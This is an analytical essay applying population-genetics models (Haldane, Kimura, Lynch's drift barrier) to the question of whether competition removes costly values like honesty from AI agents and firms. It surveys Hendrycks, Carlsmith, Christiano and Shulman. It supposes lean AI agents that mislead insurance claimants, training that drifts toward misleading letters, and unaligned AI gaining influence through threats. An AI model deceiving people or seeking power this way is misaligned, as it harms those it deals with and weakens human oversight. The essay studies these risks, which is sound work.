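# How Strong a Cost Must Be for Competition to Eliminate It

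## What it means for competition to remove a cost

Biologists and economists share the idea that if rivals differ in a way that affects how fast they grow, the faster-growing kind ends up with most of the population or market. Several writers on artificial intelligence worry that this applies to values. They argue that honesty, restraint and concern for bystanders all carry a cost, so AI systems with these values, and the companies that build them, will lose to those without. The outcome depends on the size of the cost, the number of competitors, how much luck affects growth, and how often the contest repeats, though people often present the argument as if any cost, however small, would be enough. Population genetics has had equations for some of these effects since the 1920s.

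Suppose two firms each sell an AI agent that settles insurance claims. The agents run on the same underlying model, sell at the same price and compete for the same customers. One agent will not mislead a claimant, even when doing so would save its client money. As a result, a job that costs its rival $100 costs it $100.10, $101 or $110. The extra 0.1%, 1% or 10% is the cost of the value, meaning the performance, money or speed a competitor gives up because it holds a value or acts on it. The rival is the lean competitor, which lacks the value but is otherwise identical. No real rival is otherwise identical, and that matters a good deal for what follows.

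A loss of quality can be measured on the same scale as a cost in money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, uses "alignment tax" for any extra cost of getting an AI system to behave as intended. When that cost is worse performance at a task, he proposes measuring it by the extra computing the model needs to recover the lost performance. An agent that always needs two attempts where its rival needs one has a tax of 100%. The honest claims agent has a tax of 1% if it needs a second attempt at one job in a hundred.

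### Where the extra dollar goes

Part of the cost is the thinking that the value requires. Before the agent can decline to write a misleading sentence, it has to notice that the sentence misleads, so it must represent the value somehow and check drafts against it. This adds a little work to every job, even when the agent is never tempted to mislead.

More of the cost may come from refusing options. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first has and a few more, so it sometimes comes out ahead. The average cost of refusing an option is how often the option comes up multiplied by what it would gain. If misleading a claimant would save $100 on one job in a thousand, refusing costs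 ten cents a job, which is the 0.1% case. If the chance comes up on one job in ten, refusing costs $10 a job.

The rest of the cost comes from instilling and preserving the value, which takes training, testing, and checking after each update that the agent still behaves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes this cost from that of the refused options in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He says that giving an AI good values may be expensive, but that even if it were free, the values could still be a handicap because they contain constraints. He adds that a competitor that doesn't care whether its values change over time saves whatever others spend on preventing the change.

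These costs scale differently with the number of jobs. Leike's rough guess is that OpenAI spent 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost on InstructGPT, the version it trained to follow instructions, and he thinks most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Such an outlay is spread over every job the agent does, so it would be negligible per claim for a firm that handles ten million claims a year but might matter for one that handles ten thousand. The cost of refused options doesn't fall per job as volume grows, because more jobs bring more options to refuse.

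Other writers sort costs by the form they take. Leike distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes, and AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date. This cuts across the earlier sorting, since checking that an agent is still honest can make it both more expensive and later to market. But some customers may pay more for an agent that doesn't mislead people, and a regulator may fine one that does. The net cost of a value is what it costs minus what it brings in. Competition acts on this net cost, which can be negative.

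### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. When all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin stressed that the argument requires little else and works with any mechanism of inheritance, including culture.

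Scarcity isn't a requirement either. His example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises, though neither takes anything from the other. Carlsmith, trying to define competition, suspects that it does require some scarcity. The disagreement matters in practice for the insurance agents. Say the lean firm grows 20% a year and the honest firm, 1% behind, grows 18.8%. After ten years the lean firm is 6.2 times its original size and the honest one 5.6 times. The honest firm has lost share every year but is still very successful. "Removed" can mean that a firm has a shrinking share of a growing total or that it has gone bankrupt, and a firm's share can shrink for a very long time without the firm going bankrupt.

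AI systems do not breed, but Hendrycks points out that inheritance only requires each version to resemble the one before. Developers ensure this by copying code, reusing datasets and architectures, and imitating products that sold well. He also expects plenty of variation, because different users will want different agents and some will ask for weaker constraints. That expectation could be wrong. If every insurer's agent were honest, because the law required it or because all of them ran on one honest model, there would be no lean type for selection to favor.

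### Four places it can happen

In AI these conditions can hold at several levels, from a single training run up to whole companies.

At the smallest scale, the competitors are behaviours inside one model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and an update makes answers like those more probable. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat the possible answers as a population whose shares shift at every update. From this they derive the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that gives the change in any trait's average level as that trait's covariance with reproductive success plus a term for change in transmission. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a similar process behind the answers, in which patterns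 of computation gain or lose influence over the model's actions according to the behaviour they cause.

Models also have descendants, because developers train published models further and publish the results, which others train in turn. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced families across 1.86 million models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One IBM model had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own, and the whole family included 147 models over five generations. So reproduction is very unequal. Relatives also resemble each other, at least in what Laufer and colleagues measured, which was mostly descriptive data such as licences, languages and tasks.

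They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more alike than either is to the parent, which doesn't fit the bacterial picture. It means that changes happen fast and tend to go in the same direction. Licences, for instance, drift from restrictive towards permissive. A value could disappear in the same way if one developer after another removed it, even if no model with the value ever lost a customer to one without it. Developers might still remove it because of competition, but the speed would then depend on how many of them made the same decision, which a calculation based on growth rates would miss.

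Competition also acts on deployed agents, which spread when a customer runs more copies of one and fewer of another, and on firms, which grow by reinvesting what they earn. A round is one cycle of copying or growth in which better performers gain share, like a generation in biology. Its length depends on the level. A round is one update in a training run, one release in a family of models, and perhaps one contract renewal for an agent and one financial year for a firm. As Hendrycks points out, evolution depends on how many generations have passed and hardly at all on how long they took.

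Selection at different levels can also favour opposite traits. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that spreads inside the cell by displacing the normal particles, but a fungus that carries only the mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among fungi favours the normal type. The same could happen with the insurance agents. If the scoring rule in training doesn't distinguish misleading letters from persuasive ones, each update may push the agent towards misleading letters, even as customers move to the firm whose agent doesn't send them.

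### The odds rule

The geneticist Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, measured the handicap with a "coefficient of selection." If two types start a generation in equal numbers and leave offspring in the ratio 100 to 99, the coefficient for the worse-off type is 0.01. Geneticists now write it as *s*, the fraction by which a type's growth per round falls short of its rival's.

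The basic rule takes one line to derive. Let the lean type multiply by some factor *g* in a round. The costly type then multiplies by *g*(1 − *s*). Divide one by the other and *g* drops out, which is why it made no difference whether the broth was plentiful. What remains is that every round multiplies the odds of the costly type (its numbers divided by the lean type's) by 1 − *s*:

odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

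Suppose the two insurance agents start with half the market each. After a hundred rounds, the honest agent has 47.5% of the market if the handicap *s* is 0.1%, 27% if it is 1%, and about one job in 38,000 if it is 10%. On Haldane's curve, the costly type's share falls slowly while that type is common, fastest when the two types are equally common, and slowly again once the costly type is rare.

Haldane's simple version assumes that the types don't interbreed, which suits models with a single parent. Developers sometimes merge two models into one, and the arithmetic would need to change for merged models.

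The size of a cost is a reasonable first estimate of *s*, but *s* can be larger or smaller depending on how customers respond. The two are nearly equal if each firm spends all its revenue on doing more jobs. With a 1% cost, the money that buys the lean firm 101 jobs buys the honest firm 100, so *s* is 0.99%. Customers can make *s* larger by switching firms. Leike thinks being 10% more expensive might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because buyers can switch easily and many would in the long run. But if no insurer can tell a 0.1% difference from noise, and the honest firm covers the ten cents out of its profits without growing any slower, *s* is close to zero.

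### Luck

Competition removes a cost completely when the last honest firm closes. The lean type has then reached fixation, meaning it has replaced all the others. This can happen because real competitors come in whole numbers. In the arithmetic alone, repeatedly multiplying the odds by 0.99 shrinks them but never brings them to zero.

Because a population has a whole number of members, chance also affects each type's share. A firm may win a huge client because two people went to school together, or lose a year to a lawsuit. Biologists use the term drift for changes in share that don't come from differences in performance. Drift is stronger in small populations, where good and bad luck average out less. Its strength depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. This can be far smaller than the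 actual number of members. A market of two hundred AI firms in which three take nearly all the revenue behaves more like a market of three. In a population that small, a slight handicap may matter less than luck, and the honest type can still reach fixation.

This makes individual cases hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry notes that a difference in reproduction rates could come from either selection or drift. It is selection only if the trait causes the difference. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with tighter safety restrictions than its competitors Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which were more widely adopted. He cautions that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. He is right, because a single launch can't separate the effect of the restrictions from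 everything else that happened that year.

### Favoured, victorious, or victorious in time

The claim that competition will remove a costly value can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be useless for the others.

In the weakest sense, competition removes a cost when selection favours the type that doesn't bear it. This requires only that the net cost be above zero, so a cost of a tenth of a percent qualifies as well as one of ten percent. Hendrycks's point about the agent with more options is an argument of this kind, about which way the odds move.

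It is harder to say whether the lean type eventually wins. A type with a small enough handicap can still win through luck, or through a head start if being large is itself an advantage. In training, the motivations a developer intended will usually score a little below the best possible. Mallen and Shlegeris think this counts against those motivations but "doesn't automatically rule them out". Carlsmith's talk is also about the eventual outcome, in the very long term, and he sets aside the next hundred years as up for grabs.

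Even if the lean type is bound to win eventually, something may end the competition first, such as a new technology that replaces both agents or a law that forbids one of them. Haldane calculated that a type with an advantage of one in a thousand needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%. If each generation is one round of competition, that takes longer than writing has existed when rounds last a year, but only a little over a year when they last an hour.

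## The claim that competition removes costly values, and the replies

Written out in full, the argument that competition removes costly values looks like this:

1. Competitors differ in whether they hold the value.
2. Copies and successors mostly keep the values of whatever they came from.
3. The value costs something, so its holders grow more slowly than lean competitors.
4. The competition continues, because nobody can stop it.
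5. Therefore the value eventually disappears.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise that any cost is enough, however small, and people who make the argument rarely state that premise. The word "eventually" makes it easy to overlook. If the rounds never run out and the population is so large that luck averages out, the odds rule does imply that any handicap takes the costly type's odds to zero in the end. If the rounds do run out, the result depends on the handicap multiplied by the number of rounds. When that product reaches one, the costly type's odds have fallen to about 37% of their starting value, and when it reaches five they are below 1%. Reaching five takes 500 rounds with a handicap of 1% and five million rounds with a handicap of one in a million.

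In some versions of the argument, a value is costly because it uses resources that could have gone into growth, and in others because it forbids certain profitable actions. The best-known reply works much better against the first kind.

### Values as spending

The most rigorous version of the claim is about settling space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) imagines colonists whose "seeds" land at stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever arrives first keeps it. If the colonists at the front were still increasing in number, some could trade a little of that growth for speed, perhaps by launching sooner, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until colonists at the front have no growth left to trade. Each star then launches a great many seeds, of which on average one survives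 to settle another star. Colonists who spend any resources on music or leisure fall behind the front.

In this model the missing premise is true, because Hanson assumes that the wave has travelled long enough for selection to be complete. He therefore doesn't need a figure for the cost, but he does need colonists who have varied values and act independently. Ten years later, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. The result also applies only to the front of the wave, behind which he expects few colonists and large amounts of unused resources.

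Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied the argument to the economy. He describes human minds copied onto computers, which hire specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Some would rather keep thinking for themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. Bostrom doesn't say how much less efficient they are. In a companion scenario, only drudgery aimed at "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output is rewarded, so he seems to think very small gains could count. But he doesn't need a number, because his stated aim is only to undermine confidence that evolution will go well by default.

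Bostrom also thinks it would be a disaster if the holders of good values lost a share of resources, even if their numbers never fell, because they could have put those resources to better use. He thinks the losses could come early, since powers that expect to be overtaken may drop their costly activities in advance. If he is right, belief in the argument could itself cause some of the damage, because a firm might abandon a value whose real cost was too small to matter.

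Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, uses the example of Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that researchers copied repeatedly in a test tube containing everything it needed. It no longer had to infect anything, so mutants that had lost the genes for infection copied faster and took over. Sotala expects technology to do the same to people by removing the constraints that made parts of human nature useful. The monster is good evidence that selection removes useless parts, but those parts made up most of the molecule. It is weak evidence about what would happen to a value that takes up a thousandth of an agent's effort.

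Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. The AI researcher Beren Millidge summarizes Alexander's worry as Malthusian in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). In this summary, AIs copy themselves until no surplus is left, and then any value that doesn't help them reproduce gives way to one that does. The cost here is anything an agent spends on something other than reproduction. The argument depends on the lack of surplus, which turns a falling share into falling numbers, though it doesn't make the odds change any faster. If lean agents can only just replace themselves, a population of a million agents with a 1% handicap will shrink to about 6,600 after 500 rounds.

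The philosopher Nick Land makes the strongest version of this claim. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. In his view, an intelligence that works only on improving itself will beat one that serves any other goal, so having another goal is itself a handicap. Carlsmith reads him as saying that capitalism is already heading towards the pursuit of power for its own sake. Land doesn't say how large the handicap is. Even if he is right about which minds would last, that wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds could exist.

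### Values as constraints

In Hendrycks's version, a constraint puts an agent at a disadvantage by ruling out options, such as breaking the law when it could get away with it. Hendrycks says that less constrained agents will "generally outperform" the others, but in his illustration he doesn't estimate how often the extra option comes up or what it is worth. He adds that it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others will build less altruistic ones that beat them. He describes a good outcome in which a single trustworthy lab dominates the market, but he thinks it is highly improbable.

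The missing figure matters less if selection is fast. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. At a thousand rounds of selection an hour, a 1% disadvantage per round would nearly eliminate a value in thirty minutes. But a modification counts as a round of selection only if something then compares the results and copies the better version. If that comparison relies on quarterly sales figures, each round takes three months, however fast the AI can modify itself.

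Carlsmith's distinction between the difficulty of instilling good values and the handicap in their content matters here because technical progress could remove only the first. Instilling good values is hard partly because goodness is harder to specify and measure than, say, clicks, and alignment research could solve that. But an AI that follows a rule against lying still can't lie, however well it understands the rule. He thinks this explains why some people remain uneasy about a world that has solved alignment. He adds that good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, refuse strategies that involve suffering, or stop to reflect where a rival would just act, but he doesn't estimate the size of any of these handicaps.

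### Stealing the rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply. He imagines a world where humans control 99% of resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does to gain influence. Each group should then do about as well as the AI, so humans should expect to end up with 99% of the future. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor. It relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins about as much influence, and the group can decide later how to use that influence.

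If this is right, a value need not put its holder at a disadvantage while the competition lasts. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants one full of paperclips should both spend the next thousand years accumulating wealth.

Carl Shulman made a similar case with numbers in 2012. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill it with good lives, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can spread just as ruthlessly and turn to creating good lives once there is nothing left to win. The instructions for doing this might add one part in a billion to a probe's data, since the probe already carries an AI and enormous databases. Most of a probe isn't data storage, so Shulman suggests the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians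 would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light, and meteorites would have a larger effect than that. The race would also end eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach.

The trillionth is a guess, but the argument would hold even if it were far off. Suppose two civilisations start ten light-years apart and expand at steady speeds. In space that isn't expanding, the faster one eventually encloses the slower in a bubble whose width is roughly the starting distance divided by the handicap. A handicap of a trillionth gives a bubble ten trillion light-years wide, far larger than the region anyone can reach, so the two split the reachable universe about evenly. The enclosure only starts to limit the slower civilisation when the handicap is around a billionth.

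Carlsmith also uses locusts, but his burn each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster. With the same starting distance, a 1% speed disadvantage leaves the slower side with a bubble about a thousand light-years wide, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. So Shulman and Carlsmith mostly agree about the logic, but their example costs differ by a factor of ten billion. The 1% is an illustration too, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics. Shulman would have the Eudaimonians also burn things at first, wherever that gains more than it uses up, and stop as the unclaimed territory runs out. That helps if burning one galaxy wins several others, but only locusts would burn a galaxy to win a hundredth of one.

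The number of stops matters as well as the speed. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while settlers who launch directly at distant targets go through only a few.

Hanson replied to Shulman that waiting could work for a group that held much of the early frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. In an older exchange, Hal Finney had argued that colonies behind the frontier are no longer under selection. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, compared them to people trapped in a submarine with no hope of rescue, who are no longer under selection but still behave in ways that made sense in earlier situations. Likewise, colonists whose ancestors raced for a million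 years may not want to stop. This is a serious problem if selection shaped their values along the way, but much less of one if error-correcting code preserved the original instructions.

Carlsmith separates his locust problem from wasteful races, which he thinks Alexander's essay conflates with it. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. Even a paperclip maximiser would agree to stop burning galaxies, because it wants the metal. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies. Someone would have to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful, and Carlsmith is frightened by how much control that might take. He also admits to cheating a little, because he gets to choose the rival. Locusts may never exist. Half-locusts, which value growth slightly more than is good for everyone else, seem more likely and would have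 a smaller advantage.

Strategy-stealing protects values about what to do with resources, but it does little for values about how to get them. The honest claims agent, for example, can't copy its rival's strategy of misleading claimants and stay honest. It also can't postpone honesty until it is rich, because an agent that lies in the meantime isn't honest.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several are of this kind. An AI that doesn't need humans alive can threaten to release a plague. A group with 1% of the resources can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't sensibly make the same threat back. He also notes that only a majority can count on stealing strategies, because some strategies, such as preferring to work with people who share your values, work better when your values are common. One honest firm among twenty therefore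 can't count on stealing its competitors' strategies.

His discussion of spending is harder to accept. He says that if the AI puts everything into long-term influence while humans put in a tenth, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%, but that this is a one-time advantage. That is true if people decide once how much to set aside. If they consume nine-tenths of their income every year, they grow more slowly every year, and the odds rule applies. At a handicap of 1% a round, their odds fall tenfold every 229 rounds. Christiano would presumably answer that the savers could be taxed, and he points out that a majority can often stop a minority outright instead of copying it. He concludes that strategy-stealing isn't really true but is close enough to act on, with unaligned AI as the most important exception.

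### Competition as the source of values

Millidge argues against the claim by pointing to human beings, who came out of fierce Malthusian competition with friendship, play and a sense of fairness. If competition always destroyed such things, he argues, humans would not have them. He explains that a group that works together beats individuals who don't, but it has to deal with cheats, so its members evolve anger at cheating. "Thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb that saves people from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them.

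He also doubts that competition produces uniformity. Plankton have competed in much the same water for a very long time, and there are still many kinds. When one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The odds rule leaves it out by treating the handicap as fixed. If honest agents do better as they become rarer, perhaps because customers tired of being misled look for them, the handicap can reach zero or turn into an advantage before the last one disappears.

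This is a good reply to the claim that competition removes every value, but it doesn't show that competition spares values with a positive net cost. The values Millidge describes survived because they benefited their holders on balance. His conditions are also demanding. The parties need roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories, something to gain from trade, and too little computing power to calculate exactly when cheating is safe. A person making an insurance claim may deal with the agent only once, has much less power than the insurer, and faces a machine that could be very good at that calculation. People's treatment of pigs and chickens suggests what happens to those outside the bargain. One commenter on the talk added that AIs might cooperate well with each other and leave humans out, much as corporations make and keep agreements without anyone caring about a corporation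 for its own sake.

Goodness and competitiveness can also rise together for a while. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* considers a world where better technology improves both until technology reaches its limits, after which one can increase only at the expense of the other. If that is right, two centuries of improving living standards are weak evidence about what happens after that point.

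### What would settle it

The historical cases give little evidence about whether competition eliminates small costs. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming as a case of competition forcing an outcome that few people would have chosen. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land and could field more people in a fight. Even with that large advantage, farming took thousands of years to spread. Assadi also thinks many practices that look like competitive disadvantages are widespread today, such as strict limits on nuclear power. One explanation he offers is that technology now changes too fast for selection to finish with one set of practices before another becomes useful. In his later essay *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson similarly attributes the success of modern values that restrain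 capitalism to weak selection on culture.

The most important number is the net cost per round multiplied by the number of rounds before something ends the contest. Assadi names three things that could end it: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its rivals. Bostrom thinks only the first could end it, though his "singleton" could be anything from a democratic world government to a stable alliance or a shared moral code that enforces itself. The defensive advantage also matters to Shulman's reply, because civilisations that stop racing have to be able to keep what they have won. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that war in space favours the defender, but he doesn't see how they know.

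It would also help to know how much of a value its holder can postpone, whether the cost shrinks as the value becomes rare, how many competitors there are, how much luck affects their growth, and whether competitors without the cost will keep appearing. Of these writers, only Carlsmith (1%) and Shulman (a trillionth) put a number on the cost, and each chose his number to illustrate a point.

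## The smallest cost that selection can act on in a finite population

Luck has more influence in small populations, so a cost must be larger there for selection to act on it. The drift threshold is the cost at which luck and selection are about equally strong, and it is roughly one divided by the effective population size, Ne. Shulman's cost of one trillionth is below this threshold in every species whose population size has been measured. Carlsmith's 1% is above it in nearly all of them, but might be below it in a market with five firms.

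### Where the threshold comes from

In an idealised market with room for Ne firms, every place in each round goes to a copy of a firm drawn at random from the round before. If a share *p* of the firms are honest and honesty costs nothing, the number of honest firms in the next round is like the number of heads in Ne tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The share stays at *p* on average, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/Ne. With a hundred firms, half of them honest, a typical round moves the share by about five percentage points.

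If honesty has a cost *s*, the odds rule implies that the honest share *p* falls by about *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) per round. With a cost of 0.1% and half the firms honest, the share falls by about 0.025 percentage points, 1/200 of the typical effect of luck.

Selection can catch up with luck because it always pushes in the same direction, while good and bad luck partly cancel out. After *n* rounds, selection has moved the share about *n* times as far as in one round, and luck only about √*n* times as far. But in this market selection would need 40,000 rounds to match luck, and the contest won't last that long. When two equally good types start with equal shares, luck alone eliminates one of them after about 1.4 × Ne rounds on average, which is 140 rounds here. So selection has roughly Ne rounds to make a difference. A handicap of *s* needs about 1/*s* rounds to change the odds much, so it matters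 only if *s* is larger than 1/Ne.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made this exact. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a type's chance of taking over from its starting share and the mean and variance of the change in that share per generation. What counts is the mean divided by the variance. In the market above, *p*(1 − *p*) appears in both and cancels, which leaves Ne × *s*. For types with a single parent, the costly type's chance of reaching fixation from a share *p* is

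chance of fixation = (e^(2Ne·s·p) − 1) / (e^(2Ne·s) − 1)

As *s* approaches zero, this approaches *p*, so a costless type that starts with 20% of the population has a 20% chance of taking it over. A single new variant starts with a share of 1/Ne. For a cost of 0.1%, the formula gives:

| Ne | Ne × s | New costly variant's chance of taking over, relative to a costless one | Chance of taking over for a costly type that starts with half the population |
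|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 |

The figures in the last column match the shares that the odds rule predicts after Ne rounds. This fits the idea that selection has about Ne rounds to act before chance determines the outcome.

The effect of a cost increases gradually around the threshold of 1/Ne. A cost of exactly 1/Ne already makes a value much less likely to survive. A cost a tenth as large has almost no effect, and one ten times as large nearly always eliminates the value. Even a value with a negligible cost is likely to disappear if it starts out rare. If one firm in a hundred holds it, it will disappear 99 times out of 100 by luck alone, and the cost doesn't noticeably worsen those odds.

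Kimura's formula treats shares as if they changed smoothly, which is a poor description of five firms. The Moran process, another standard model, handles small numbers exactly. At each step one competitor makes a copy of itself, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a competitor picked at random. Suppose four of the five competitors are honest and the fifth is a lean newcomer with a 1% advantage. Whenever the number of lean competitors changes, it is 1.01 times as likely to go up as down. The newcomer's chance of eventually taking over is

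(1 − 1/1.01) / (1 − 1/1.01⁵) = 20.4%

A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would have a 20% chance of taking over a market with four other firms. An honest newcomer among four lean firms has a 19.6% chance. If honest and lean newcomers arrive rarely and equally often, the market will be entirely honest about 49% of the time. If lean newcomers arrive ten times as often as honest ones, that falls to about 9%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the change in the mix of newcomers, since the cost of honesty is the same in both cases.

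Conventions for the threshold differ by about a factor of two. The exponent in Kimura's formula is 2Ne·s for types with one parent and 4Ne·s for organisms that carry two copies of each gene, the case he worked out in detail. In the Moran process it is closer to N·s. Some authors therefore set the threshold at 1/Ne and others at 1/(2Ne). The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody knows Ne for AI to within a factor of ten.

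### Costs too small to remove

Kimura later argued that most molecular changes that spread through a species make no difference to fitness. His neutral theory implied that such changes build up at a steady rate per generation, so proteins should evolve more slowly per year in animals with long generations. Biologists found that the yearly rate was much the same in animals with long and short generations. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta proposed an explanation, now called the nearly neutral theory, in which many of the changes are slightly harmful. Animals with long generations also tend to have small populations, where the threshold is higher and more of the slightly harmful changes can spread by chance, which makes up for having fewer generations per year. In her theory, the same mutation can be effectively harmless in one species and almost certain to disappear in another.

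Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, used the threshold to set a general limit on how far selection can improve any trait. His best-known example is the accuracy with which cells copy DNA. Most copying errors that matter are harmful, so selection favours greater accuracy. But each improvement leaves less damage for the next one to prevent, and once the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/Ne, selection can no longer promote it. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. If it applies to firms, competition will cut waste only until the remaining savings would give a firm an advantage of about 1/Ne.

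Biologists can test this with measured costs. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) added up the energy a cell uses on a gene and divided it by the energy the cell uses in its lifetime. They measured energy in ATP, the molecule that powers nearly everything a cell does. By the same reasoning as for the insurance agents, the gene's share of the cell's energy gives a good estimate of *s*, because an extra gene lengthens the time a cell needs to gather enough energy to divide.

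*The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a draft textbook chapter, compares the energy cost of extra DNA with the threshold for selection. Copying one extra base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, takes a bacterium about 100 ATP out of a budget of around 30 billion, or three parts in a billion. Free-living bacteria typically have an Ne of about 100 million, so the threshold is one part in 100 million, and selection can remove a useless insertion of only ten letters. In a yeast cell, which is about a hundred times larger, each letter takes only one part in ten billion of the energy budget. In a typical animal or plant cell, each letter takes about one part in 100 billion, so even 100,000 useless letters take only one part in a million. That is right at the threshold for many invertebrates but far below it for vertebrates with an Ne near 10,000, in which a useless stretch would have to be millions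 of letters long for selection to act on its energy cost.

Making protein takes much more energy than storing DNA. *The cost of a new gene* (2015), a post on biochemist Larry Moran's blog Sandwalk, uses this to explain why animals can have a lot of useless DNA and RNA copied from it, but not much useless protein. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) reports that duplicating any gene in yeast has a cost that selection can act on, whereas many genes in the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis* could be duplicated without selection opposing it. For a typical yeast gene, the smallest increase in protein production that selection can act on is about 2%.

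They also describe an experiment that suggests energy accounts can underestimate costs. Researchers made *E. coli* produce the proteins for digesting lactose when no lactose was present. Growth slowed by more than a proportional cost would predict, perhaps because the unneeded proteins interfered with other processes. A safety check in an AI system could similarly have a cost beyond the computing it uses if it interferes with something else.

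According to the chapter, small costs can also slowly accumulate as long as each addition is below the threshold, and the total need not become a lasting burden, because evolution may later put some of the additions to use. Suppose a firm's honesty costs 1% in total, through a hundred separate checks that each cost 0.01%. With an Ne of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. A single rival that drops all the checks at once has an advantage of ten times the threshold. By Kimura's formula it takes over only about 2% of the time, but that is twenty times its chance with no advantage, and if such rivals keep appearing, one will eventually succeed. A rival that drops just one check has an advantage of a tenth of the threshold, which raises its chance only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Competition therefore removes a value more easily if the value can be dropped all at once. A single instruction to be honest is easy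 to drop this way, but habits spread across thousands of training examples might not be.

### How well the threshold predicts what happens

Some of the best evidence comes from amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. By the chapter's accounting, making one takes between 12 and 71 ATP, depending on the amino acid, so a cell could save energy by using those that need less ATP where the protein would work equally well. The saving is largest in proteins that the cell makes in bulk. In two species of bacteria, the amino acids in the most heavily produced proteins take nearly 10% less ATP to make on average. The difference is about 1% in yeast and 3% in a flour beetle. As expected, the effect is strongest in bacteria, which have the largest populations of the three groups. Yeast should show a larger effect than the beetle but shows a smaller one, though these are separate studies of single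 species.

Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, looked for the same pattern in 120 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms. Species with a small Ne generally had a higher ratio of variants that change a protein to variants that don't. Most changes to proteins are harmful, so weaker selection should raise this ratio.

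*Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* (Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cost calculation for phytoplankton using phosphorus and nitrogen instead of energy. The benefit of deleting 100 letters of unused DNA ranged from one part in a trillion to one part in a million. When phosphorus was the scarce nutrient, the benefit was above the threshold for selection in 31 of 97 species, mostly ones that need very little phosphorus. Consistent with this, species with low nutrient needs have smaller genomes. The benefit was largest when cells were close to starving. A commenter on Sandwalk made a similar argument about energy in 2015, that a few extra letters of DNA are only a very small disadvantage to a well-fed population. The same value could also cost an AI company almost nothing in a boom and much more when money is short.

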